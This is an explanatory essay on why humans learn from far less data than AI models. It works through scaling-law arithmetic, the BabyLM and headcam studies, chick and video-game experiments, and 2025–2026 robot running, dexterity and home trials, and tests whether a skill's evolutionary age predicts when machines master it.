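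$$\frac{10^{13}}{2\times10^{8}} = 50{,}000 \qquad\qquad \frac{10^{14}}{2\times10^{8}} = 500{,}000$$

Patel calls the difference close to a millionfold, which would require about 200 trillion tokens. A token is roughly three-quarters of a word, so the ratios would be a quarter lower if both sides were counted in words. The human figure is less certain. Recordings of children under four suggest that they hear a few million words a year from adults. At that rate, they would hear tens of millions by age 12, which would widen the gap.

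A two-year-old who has heard 10 million words has encountered a millionth of the language in a training set of 10 trillion tokens. But she can't draft a contract or translate Finnish, as a model trained on that set can, so the ratio compares learners with very different abilities.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Patel concludes from the gap that people learn differently from today's models. He rejects the reply that evolution was humanity's pretraining, partly because the genome is far too small to hold a trained network.

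His other argument is harder to answer. If pretraining only gave a model what evolution gives people, the model should then learn each new skill with about as little teaching and practice as a person needs. Instead, AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a single skill, while an educated person can learn another programming language with far less help. During training, a model may attempt one problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might try it once or twice.

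Other writers argued in 2026 that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, but only after some sixteen years of seeing, moving and watching traffic. Pretrained models can also learn quickly, and many can use an unfamiliar notation after one example or a new programming tool after reading its manual once. AI companies have also had little reason to make models learn from less text, because collecting more has usually been cheaper than developing a better way to use it.

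A child also learns words while looking at, touching and hearing the things they refer to. One estimate, based on cells from guinea pigs, is that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over the 200 million seconds that a child is awake before turning 12, that makes

$$10^{7}\times 2\times10^{8} = 2\times10^{15}\ \text{bits} = 250\ \text{terabytes}$$

A training set of 40 trillion tokens takes up about 80 terabytes at two bytes per token. Measured in bytes, a child gets more data than a language model. Patel estimates that the senses supply the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, in which case the model would get at least a hundred times more than the child. Both comparisons are weak evidence, because there is no agreed way to convert sight into tokens and much of what the eye sends is repetitive.

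Patel's better reply is that people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else. Deaf people who communicate by signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million words. These cases show that children don't need large amounts of visual data to become intelligent, but not that they could do without their senses altogether, since a blind child still touches, hears and moves.

Steven Byrnes, whose theory of the brain Marblestone drew on, objects to the driving example. He agrees that a teenager's earlier life counts as experience, but points out that nobody can take an existing general learning program, train it on the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. If anyone knew how, he argues, they would have done it already, because it would be much easier than what the self-driving companies have done.

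This comparison is the right one because it counts the early experience of both learners. But the fact that nobody has built such a driver doesn't prove that no known method would work. Driving programs have to run on a car's small computer, and Tesla's Hardware 4 has only 16 gigabytes of memory. One defender of current methods estimated a roughly 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has tried this either, so the disagreement rests on guesses about the result.

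### What a larger network would save

Another explanation for the gap is that the brain is simply bigger. It has about 100 trillion synapses, while Patel puts the largest models at roughly 5 trillion weights, and larger networks need less data to reach the same level. He uses a formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper to argue that size can't be enough. The paper fits a language model's loss $L$ to its number of weights $N$ and its number of training tokens $D$:

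$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

$E$, $A$ and $B$ are constants. The second term is the penalty for a small network and the third is the penalty for limited data. Training costs rise with $N \times D$. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when

$$0.34\,\frac{A}{N^{0.34}} = 0.28\,\frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

so the size penalty is then $0.28/0.34 \approx 0.82$ times the data penalty. An infinitely large network would have no size penalty at all. The data penalty could therefore grow to 1.82 times its old value without changing the loss, and the data needed would shrink by a factor of

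$$1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

Patel rounds this to ten. Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which lower the saving to a factor of about seven.

The saving in text is larger for a model that is small for its amount of data, because more of its loss comes from its limited size. Meta trained its smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens. An infinitely large network could match that model with 50 to 170 times less text, depending on the fit, which is still far short of 50,000 times less.

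The calculation shows that adding weights to this kind of network won't reduce the amount of text it needs to what a person needs. It doesn't show how much more efficient people are, because the formula measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people are worse at this than even fairly small language models. After 200 million words, a person hasn't reached the model's loss but has learned other things that the formula doesn't measure.

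Changing how a model is trained can also change the formula's constants. Lee and colleagues reported in 2026 that they first trained a language model on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple local rules. These grids contain no language, but to predict them the model has to work out a hidden rule from what came before. After 160 million tokens, it learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model that started from scratch. It also did better than a model first trained on ten times as much web text. The gain is small compared with the gap in experience between toddlers and machines, but it shows that a useful prior for language can come from something much simpler than language.

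### Language models on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge tests how much a model can learn from the amount of language a child gets. Since 2023, researchers have competed to train the best model on at most 10 million or at most 100 million words. A child has encountered roughly 100 million words by the age of 12 or 13. The rules also limit how many times a model can go through the text, but not how much computing power it uses, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out.

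*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, November 2025) reports the latest results, comparing 32 models on a range of tests. One test, BLiMP, gives a model pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks" and checks whether it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. Some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-weight Llama model trained on trillions.

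The models did much worse on other tests. They scored below both people and the large Llama on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, the entries scored between about 50% and 56%, where guessing would give 50%. A separate study at the same workshop found that models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children at detecting when a speaker says too little or something irrelevant.

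Learning grammar evidently doesn't require trillions of words or inborn rules, at least for the sentence patterns that the BLiMP benchmark covers. Common sense is harder to learn from words, because children learn things like what happens to a dropped cup by dropping it, and people rarely describe such things to each other.

These small models also can't learn reliably from examples in a prompt, an ability that makes large models look like fast learners. Charpentier and colleagues concluded that 100 million words are too few for a model to develop it. They cite evidence that the circuits for this ability appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 20 to 40 times the BabyLM limit. A model may pick up a new notation from one example, but only after reading far more words than any child hears. This weakens the claim that the gap only reflects an unfair comparison, since children learn new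 words quickly long before they have heard a billion words.

Ten times as much text raised the best average score on the challenge's language tests only modestly, from 58.3 points with 10 million words to 63.0 with 100 million. The winning design from 2024, which the organisers entered for comparison, beat every new entry on the larger data set.

Copying the way children learn has helped models less than one might expect. Many teams tried giving their models easy text first, but the most effective changes were to the network's design or its training goal. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites a study in English, French and German in which training on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve grammar. In one track, a larger model could correct or score what a small model wrote, as a parent might, but the models trained this way generally did worse than those trained on text alone. Wilcox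 (2025) concludes from the first challenge that models can learn robust rules of language from a human-sized data set, though not yet by plausibly human means. A researcher who took part in 2024 was more hopeful, writing in The Transmitter (2025) that some inspiration from how people acquire language can improve learning.

The 100 million words of training text aren't much like a child's experience. Only 29 million are speech addressed to children, and the rest includes 20 million words of film subtitles and 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the 2026 challenge, which adds Dutch and Chinese and will show whether the results depend on English.

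Training models on images as well as text hasn't helped so far, though it should if sight explains why children learn so quickly. The 2025 track for such models received one entry, which did worse than the organisers' own models. This may be partly because the images were captioned photographs that another network had converted into numbers before the teams received them, whereas a child sees a continuous scene and can move to get a better view.

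### One child's camera and a chick's first object

In a 2024 study in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University used more realistic images. These came from a light camera that a child in Australia wore on his head for a few hours a week between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The team paired frames from 61 hours of the video, about 1% of his waking life, with 37,500 transcribed utterances.

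Their network learned to give similar internal codes to a frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different codes to frames and words from different moments. When tested with a word such as "ball", it chose the matching picture out of four 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 67%. When the team shuffled which words went with which frames before training, the network did little better than chance.

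A network with no special machinery for learning words can learn to match some words to things using a small part of one child's experience. It did have advantages over the child, because people had already divided the speech into words, and most of the words tested named visible things. The main test pictures also came from that child's video. On clean photographs of unfamiliar objects, the network's score dropped to about 35%. CLIP had never trained on a toddler's blurred and tilted view, so the near tie on the main test makes the smaller model look better than it is.

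Vong and Lake checked in 2025 whether the result depended on one child. They used automatic transcripts of more than 500 hours of video from three children. Networks trained on each child's recordings learned to match words to things. Emin Orhan and Lake had also trained networks on about 200 hours of one child's video without words. The best of these averaged about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

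Researchers can control what a chick sees, which they cannot do with a child. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University hatches chicks in darkness and raises them in chambers whose walls are screens. In one experiment, chicks spent their first week with a single virtual object that turned through only 60 degrees. The following week, the screens showed that object from new angles beside an unfamiliar one. The chicks had become attached to the first object as if it were their mother, and they spent more time near it even when they saw it from these new angles.

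In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood gave vision transformers the same visual experience as the chicks. These networks had earlier needed 300 million pictures to outperform convolutional networks. The team built the chamber in a video-game engine, moved a virtual chick around it and recorded what the chick would have seen. The networks learned from the recordings by treating views close together in time as views of the same thing. They could then recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks could, and the team concluded that vision transformers need no more data than a newborn animal's visual system.

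This result suggests that much of the networks' apparent need for data comes from training on unrelated photographs instead of a continuous view. But the tests were not quite equal. The researchers measured what a network had learned by training a simple classifier on its output with labelled examples, while the chicks received no labels. A chick also has to decide for itself what to look at and where to go.

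In a 2024 experiment, the same laboratory worked with the psychologists Tomer Ullman and Elizabeth Spelke to raise some chicks in a virtual world where an object that went out of view always reappeared in a different place. The chicks saw thousands of these events and not one normal disappearance, but they still searched as if objects stay where they were last seen, just like chicks from an ordinary world. Their expectation therefore did not come from what they had seen. A network that only learned to predict its input would presumably have learned that hidden objects reappear elsewhere.

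Recognising an object from a new angle may need little more than a general way of learning and the right stream of images. But the assumption that objects still exist when hidden seems to be innate, at least in chicks.

### Games without familiar cues

Adults use assumptions like these when they play a new video game. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, and fetches a key to open a door. They changed the graphics to hide one kind of cue at a time, but kept the same layout and shortest route. In one version they changed how ladders work instead. A different group of 120 people played each version without instructions.

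| What players could no longer rely on | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original game) | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Climbing a ladder by pressing "up" | 3.6 | 6 |
| Recognising what objects are | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Seeing which surfaces they can walk on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Surfaces, and similar things looking alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| What objects are, and objects standing out | 7.7 | 20.2 |
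| All the visual cues together | 20 | 40 |

Hiding the meaning of objects changed what people did as well as how long they took. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did when both were plain coloured blocks. Misleading pictures slowed people down more than plain blocks did. When enemies and spikes looked like coins and ice cream, and the key and door looked like dangers, the average time rose to 6.1 minutes.

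With all the cues hidden, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. Twenty minutes may understate how hard this version was, because the slowest players probably quit.

The general assumptions mattered more than the specific ones. Making objects hard to pick out, or making similar things look different, slowed players more than hiding only the meaning of keys and spikes. This partly supports the evolutionary account, since knowing that keys open doors must come from culture, while noticing distinct objects may be innate. But all the players were adults, and many had probably played similar games, so the experiment can't show where any of the assumptions came from.

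It also doesn't show that people without these assumptions learn as slowly as machines. On a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal graphics and 6,500 with uninformative ones, while a learning program with a built-in reward for curiosity needed about 4 million with either. Hiding the cues therefore reduced the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. In the larger game, hiding every visual cue slowed people down elevenfold. With the same slowdown in the smaller game, they would still have needed about 120 times fewer presses than the program. They still had other useful knowledge, such as that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left.

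Programs have since become much faster learners. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, learns a model of each game and uses it to plan ahead. Starting from scratch, it beat the standard human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play. It did best at games that reward quick reactions and give points often. In Private Eye, which requires long exploration before scoring, it got about 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for a person. Learning from scratch can therefore be fast, but a program without good assumptions may never find anything to learn from.

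### A program with the assumptions built in

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) tested EMPA, a program that starts with human-like assumptions. EMPA is built to assume that a game contains objects of different kinds, that objects of one kind behave alike, that some objects chase or flee, and that things happen when objects touch. It searches for the set of rules that best explains what it has observed. To learn more, it plans ways to bring together objects that it hasn't yet seen touch, using its current rules to predict what each move would do.

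The team compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. All the objects were plain coloured blocks, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster. They measured learning efficiency as

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

In a game called Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person, which gives it a $\kappa$ of at least 0.005. DDQN, a standard program that starts with no such assumptions, took 250,000 steps to finish two levels and never finished a third. Its $\kappa$ is at most 0.0000032, more than 1,500 times lower.

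EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. People and EMPA touched a deadly object only a few times before avoiding it, while DDQN typically touched one hundreds or thousands of times.

EMPA needed planned exploration as well as knowledge of what kinds of rules to expect. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced that exploration with mostly random moves, EMPA failed about as many games as DDQN. It also failed more often when they removed its methods for breaking a goal into smaller ones. This fits Sloman and Chappell's suggestion that animals inherit a drive to experiment as well as knowledge. That drive may be why weaverbirds and toddlers learn so much from practice.

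EMPA did have a great deal of help. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it never had to find them in an image. The team also gave it a subset of the language in which people had written the games. For games with ten kinds of object, that subset allows about $3.6\times10^{37}$ possible rule sets, and picking out one of them takes

$$\log_2(3.6\times10^{37}) \approx 125\ \text{bits}$$

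A learner who gained one bit of information from each step could identify the rules in about 125 steps. DDQN had to adjust a large network with no prior information that such rules existed.

The experiment is good evidence that a program with suitable assumptions can learn a new game nearly as fast as a person, without a brain-sized network or an unknown learning rule. It is weaker evidence about grass, cups and stairs, because nobody has a compact language that is sure to contain the right description of them. Tsividis and colleagues also leave open whether people's assumptions come from evolution or experience, and whether machines could learn them without an engineer writing them in.

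## What robots can do in 2026, and whether the order of progress fits evolution

On a prepared course, robots now run faster than any person. Robots from Figure, a leading developer, finish a chore in an unfamiliar home only slightly more than half the time. Running and handling objects are both ancient skills, so the evolutionary account has to explain why machines have done so much better at running.

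A video of a robot at work doesn't always show what is controlling it. A person may be steering it remotely (teleoperation), or it may be repeating movements that engineers programmed for one spot. Epoch AI excludes both kinds of robot when it assesses autonomous robots, although together they make up most industrial robots in use. It rates the rest by success rate, speed compared with a person, cost, and how well a skill transfers to new places and objects.

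### Running

Most of the robots in Beijing's first humanoid half-marathon, in April 2025, failed to finish, according to Reuters (2026). The winning robot took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. A year later the winning time was 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to the Associated Press's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). The human record is about 57 minutes.

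A remotely controlled robot crossed the finish line first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds. But the rules multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2 (China Daily, 2026), so its time counted as about 58 minutes and the title went to a robot that steered itself. Only about 40% of the entries steered themselves.

The half-marathon course included more than ten types of terrain, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). But Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) reports that the teams had mapped and rehearsed the route, and that support crews followed the robots. A robot of the same type as the winner crashed into a barricade, fell, and waited for its handlers to pick it up. Brooks told the magazine that the race was a publicity stunt, because the robots never had to deal with people or an unknown place. Alan Fern, who trains two-legged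 robots at Oregon State University, compared their autonomy to that of a car that can stay in its lane. He would have been more interested in seeing a robot put down in a crowded market it had never seen.

Fern credits the faster times to engineering and investment, and doesn't think they needed any new science. A two-legged robot called Cassie, which engineers had trained by trial and error in simulation, had already run five kilometres outdoors in 2021. Heat was the main obstacle over long distances, according to Yanran Ding of the University of Michigan. The phone company Honor, which made the winning robot, cooled its motors with circulating liquid. The fastest robots also had light shins and feet, which waste less energy each time they hit the ground.

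The same pattern appeared in August at the World Humanoid Robot Games, also in Beijing. A robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. The winning time over 1,500 metres fell from 6 minutes 34 seconds in 2025 to 2 minutes 21.6 seconds. But several sprinters could stop only by hitting a padded barrier, and staff had to spray some with fire extinguishers, according to Associated Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). Their builders had removed the hands, wrists and several other joints to save weight, as Scott Walter, who researches robotics companies for an investment fund, explained in Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026).

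These public races have official times, so they are better evidence than a company's own film. They measure only part of what a toddler does, though. A toddler is slow, but she can stop, turn round, carry a toy and walk among other people without hurting them. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot. Current designs balance by swinging their legs with powerful motors, and if the robot falls anyway, its legs can keep moving fast. A robot twice as large in every direction has eight times the mass and topples from twice the height, so its fall releases 16 times as much energy.

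### Why hands are harder than legs

Suppose a gripper holds a glass between two fingers, each pressing with force $F$. Friction keeps the glass from slipping as long as

$$2\mu F \ge mg$$

where $m$ is the mass of the glass, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ describes how well the surfaces grip each other. For a 300-gram glass and $\mu = 0.5$, each finger must press with at least 2.9 newtons. If the glass is wet and $\mu$ drops to 0.2, the minimum rises to 7.4 newtons. A robot that always squeezed hard enough for the wet glass would crush a paper cup.

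A small error in position can also cause a large error in force. If a stiff gripper applies an extra 10 newtons for every millimetre it closes too far, a one-millimetre error more than quadruples the force on the dry glass. Soft fingertips reduce this problem but make it harder to know exactly where the object is.

Instead of calculating any of this, people notice the first tiny slips at the edge of a fingertip and tighten their grip within about a tenth of a second. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of one hand, with some 1,000 at the tip of each finger. One type detects the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. Other sensors, in the muscles and tendons, measure stretch and tension.

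He also describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

This is good evidence that people normally rely on touch, but weaker evidence that machines need it. The woman had learned to handle matches with feeling in her fingertips and had only just lost it. A reader of Brooks's essay mentioned another woman, born without a sense of touch, who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work requires, and that nobody without touch could find the right object in a pocket they can't see into.

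Controlling legs is easier in most of these respects. A foot usually meets one large, firm surface, and engineers can simulate that contact well enough to train robots on it. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a balance controller that Figure trained in more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel. If they all ran at normal speed, one hour would provide about 23 years of practice. Nobody can yet simulate grease, peanut butter or crumpled cotton as reliably.

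### Brooks's case against learning from video

In September 2025 Brooks used the evidence about touch to question companies' plans to teach humanoid robots from videos of people working. Figure planned to use first-person video, and Tesla had given workers helmets and backpacks with five cameras. Brooks argued that neural networks had succeeded with speech, images and text partly because people already had good ways to record and transmit what mattered. Nobody has an equivalent way to record and replay touch, so he thinks even a huge collection of videos would leave out much of what hands do.

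Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. Most training produces a policy, a rule that uses current sensor readings to choose the next movement. He suspects that people instead follow a plan made of smaller tasks and use touch to adjust each one. He predicted that profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

Developers disagree with Brooks in different ways. Figure's *Introducing Index*, which announces an app for collecting data from people about physical tasks, calls generalisation "a Data Problem". *Project Go-Big* reports the company's first result from human video alone, a robot that could navigate cluttered spaces, which doesn't require skilled hands. Figure then added palm cameras and fingertip touch sensors for its Helix 02 system, which moved its robots closer to what Brooks recommended.

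Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, has tested his argument more directly because its robots have no force sensors. It builds vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They start from a network pretrained on text and images, then learn from recordings of people steering robots. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the roboticist Benjie Holson explained that images from a wrist camera show the rubber fingertips bending and the object deforming, and the network can infer from this how hard the robot is pressing.

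So video can contain information about force, which weakens Brooks's argument. But it does this best when the camera is beside a soft gripper and can see it bend. In film of a person, the hand often hides where it touches the object. Physical Intelligence's recordings also include the robot's own movements, while film of a person doesn't show what a robot's motors should do. The company's results are therefore strong evidence that a robot can do many things without touch sensors, but only weak evidence that watching people is enough to learn them.

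### Fifteen household challenges

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (September 2025), Holson, who works with Brooks at Robust.AI, set robots fifteen tasks that most people find easy and demonstrated them himself. A general-purpose robot had to do a task autonomously in one uncut video at normal speed, and could take up to ten times as long as he had.

The table lists the first robot to meet each challenge by the time Holson published a second, harder set. PI (Physical Intelligence) and Sunday Robotics are companies, and IHMC is a research institute in Florida.

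| | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push open a door with a round knob: IHMC | Push open a self-closing door: unclaimed | Pull open a self-closing door: PI |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: PI | Turn a sock inside out: PI | Hang up and button a dress shirt: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels: PI | Make a peanut butter sandwich: PI | Use a key: PI, in an easier version |
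| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-waste bag: PI | Peel an orange by hand: unclaimed |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a sponge: PI | Clean peanut butter off the gripper: PI | Wash a greasy pan: PI |

That makes 12 of the 15 tasks, or 11 without the key. Holson wanted the robot to hold the key and turn it the right way round using only one hand, and *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* lists that version as unclaimed. Scientific American credits Physical Intelligence with 11 tasks, which seems to include peeling an orange with a metal tool. The company itself doesn't count the orange.

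Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year to a year and a half, but robots met nearly all the challenges within three months. He had thought using a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors, and now says he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers can do.

The videos show that a robot can do each task, but not how often. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%, with robots completing 72% of the steps on average. At that rate, a robot has a 97% chance of producing at least one good video in five attempts. If it had to do ten such chores in a row, the chance that all ten would work is

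$$0.52^{10} \approx 0.0014$$

or about one in 700. To finish all ten on 95% of days, it would need to succeed at each chore 99.5% of the time.

The company needed less than nine hours of new recordings for most of the tasks. It also trained a comparison model on the same tasks, starting from a standard network trained on text and images but no robot recordings. That model never completed a task and got 9% of the way on average. Earlier training on robot recordings therefore made a very large difference, even though the recordings came from other tasks.

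Some readers complained that the cleaning looked more like waving a sponge about than getting anything clean, so Holson's second set of tasks includes wiping up ketchup until no residue remains. It also includes catching an egg, opening a granola bar and putting a cover on a duvet. He thinks robots now have about the dexterity of a three-year-old with the patience of a computer, but their success rate is too low to support that comparison.

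### Trials in unfamiliar homes

A robot that can fold one kind of towel on one table may fail when the light or the towel changes. Holson estimates that each step towards more general ability takes about ten times as much data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes getting a simple task right in a new place as the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility or dexterity.

In April 2026, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reported that one model could recombine skills it had learned for different tasks, for instance to operate new kitchen appliances. In another test, a two-armed industrial robot folded T-shirts with 80% success, although nobody had recorded that robot folding anything. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* adds that experienced human operators did about as well when they first tried to steer the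 same robot through the task. Because the operators also had to use the robot's arms and grippers, the comparison suggests that some of the gap between people and robots comes from the difference between their hands.

In September, Figure published the most demanding home trial. Its robots had to tidy a living room, fold and put away towels, and make a bed in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that were new to them. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model that Figure had not pretrained on its recordings of human behaviour. Figure had trained the robots on these tasks elsewhere but did no extra training in the test homes.

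Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that no independent researchers have reviewed these figures. If they are accurate, they are the strongest evidence so far against Brooks, because data from people improved performance sixfold in homes the robots had never seen. But Holson had already explained that towels and T-shirts suit current robots because handling them takes little force and no fine finger control, and an error of a centimetre or two hardly matters. Picking up toys and straightening a bedspread are similar. A trial with oranges, buttons and wet glasses would be a better test of whether robots need touch.

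Robots on sale or in commercial use still depend on people. The company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot whose owners can book a remote expert to supervise tasks it can't do alone. When a laundry robot called Isaac gets stuck, a remote worker takes over, according to Quartz's *China's robot Olympics just ended*. A customer of Physical Intelligence reports that each new model has worked better than the last, but also mentions a remote intervention team. Because people can step in remotely, a tidy room doesn't show that a robot cleaned it without help.

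Other trials use easier surroundings. As Shen and Du (2026) report in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, a wheeled robot called SeeLight S1 fetched bread and heated chicken in under eight minutes in a model apartment, and its makers have put the first 100 into household testing. At a BMW factory in South Carolina, Figure's earlier robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. BMW added safety barriers, and the robot did much the same job each time.

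By October, a San Francisco company was offering humanoid robots as home cleaners (Frandino, 2026, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*). But no robot can yet reliably do all the laundry, from sorting clothes to ironing them, according to interest.co.nz. The household contest at the Beijing games tested longer sequences of tasks like this. Robots had to interrupt their chores to fetch a parcel and then resume, and laundry was worth 125 of the 300 points (eWeek, *Humanoid Robots Make Beds, Move Luggage in China's Latest Work Test*). Roberts, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, thinks the hardest part of such work is noticing that something has gone wrong and deciding what to do next.

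### Machines that build

The closest machines to a nest-building bird are robots that build structures, and some work well without central control. In 2014 Justin Werfel, Kirstin Petersen and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard described TERMES, a team of small climbing robots inspired by termites. A program first turned a picture of the desired structure into traffic rules. Each robot then carried bricks up the growing structure and decided where to put them based on what it could sense nearby. The robots didn't need to communicate with one another because the half-built structure provided enough information, much as a ring of grass prompts a weaverbird's next move.

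TERMES reproduced the bird's coordination but avoided its problems with materials. Unlike strips of grass, the robots' bricks had magnets and shaped surfaces, which the researchers designed to help each brick settle into place. A robot that put one down slightly crooked would usually still get a straight wall.

In 2023, engineers at ETH Zurich used an autonomous 12-tonne excavator to build a retaining wall 65 metres long and six metres high from boulders and pieces of old concrete. The machine scanned each piece, calculated where it would fit and stacked it without mortar. No two pieces were alike, so it couldn't repeat one movement as a factory robot does. But a boulder keeps its shape when the gripper picks it up, and the machine can scan it first and then plan without time pressure.

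Robots have needed other kinds of help to build with flexible material. In 2015 another team at ETH Zurich used small drones to knot and braid ropes between two scaffolds into a bridge that could carry a person. Cameras around the room tracked the drones, and the scaffolds gave them fixed points to attach the ropes. That same year, architects and engineers in Stuttgart used a robot arm to lay sticky carbon fibres inside an inflated plastic dome, an idea they took from the water spider's underwater nest. The arm measured its contact force and adjusted as the soft dome moved. This is closer to the weaverbird's method, but glue fastened the fibres.

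Engineers have therefore built separate machines that match several parts of nest-building, including coordinating locally, handling irregular pieces, tying knots and adjusting their movements based on force. None of these machines could find a springy strip outdoors, hold it against a twig and feel whether a loop had caught. Doing all of this would require the sense of touch that household robots are only beginning to get.

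### The order in which machines gained skills

If a skill's evolutionary age made it hard for machines, they should have mastered the oldest skills last. The next table compares each skill's rough age with the date when machines first reached a human standard on a particular test.

| Skill | Rough evolutionary age | Human standard that machines reached | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Over 500 million years, for eyes that form images | Fewer errors than a trained person at naming objects in ImageNet photographs | 2015 |
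| Locomotion | About 370 million years, for legs on land | Faster than the human half-marathon record, on a mapped course | April 2026 |
| Grasping | About 55 million years, for primate hands | None for general household objects | Not yet |
| Language | At least 100,000 years | Above the human baseline on SuperGLUE, a set of reading tests | January 2021 |
| Mathematics | About 2,500 years, for written proofs | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 |
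| Programming | Under 200 years | All 12 problems at the world finals for university teams, where the best human team solved 11 | September 2025 |

Ranking the skills from oldest to youngest, and from last mastered to first, allows a simple check. If $d$ is the difference between a skill's two ranks and $n$ is the number of skills, Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

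Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, would be 1 if older skills always came later and −1 if they always came earlier. The squared rank differences add up to 40, so $\rho \approx -0.14$. On these six tests, a skill's age doesn't predict the order.

This result depends heavily on the tests used. If vision has to be good enough to guide a hand in an unfamiliar kitchen, machines haven't achieved it. Ranking vision as tied with grasping for last place raises the correlation to 0.67. Requiring robots to walk as well as a toddler, safely among people and clutter, makes it 0.70.

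A supporter of the evolutionary account could reasonably prefer those stricter standards, because animals evolved to use their eyes and legs together in unpredictable places. But by those standards, vision, walking and grasping all fail mainly because robots can't yet cope with new surroundings, so these failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Six skills are also too few for a statistical conclusion, and nobody chose them at random, which is the flaw Narayanan found in Moravec's paradox.

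The order of progress within physical skills is a more specific problem for the simplest version of the account. Legs are several times older than primate hands, yet robots could run long before they could handle household objects. Grasping would be older than legs if we dated it from jaws, which fish evolved more than 400 million years ago, but seizing prey doesn't take the fine control needed to fit a key into a lock. If we can choose between jaws and hands after seeing the results, the account predicts little.

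### Erdil's forecasts after 22 months

Erdil published his forecasts on 27 December 2024. He ranked kinds of work by how soon AI would partly or fully automate them. He gave no dates, so we can score only the order.

He expected the abstract parts of mathematics and science to be among the first that machines could do, and mathematics has been his clearest success. His forecast for science is only partly right, because research involves more than solving problems that someone else has chosen. His forecast for software engineering has also held up well. Programs now write a great deal of working code, though people still decide much of what to build and whether it is good enough.

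He also expected early progress in art that needs no physical skill, and music fits that forecast well. In a 2025 survey by Ipsos for the streaming service Deezer, 97% of 9,000 people failed to sort three tracks into AI-made and human-made ones. Fooling listeners with a song is easier than writing a novel that readers value, so this forecast was also only partly right. His forecast for management is the hardest to judge. He expected AI to make managers more productive, not to replace them, and nobody has a good measure of how much it has raised their productivity.

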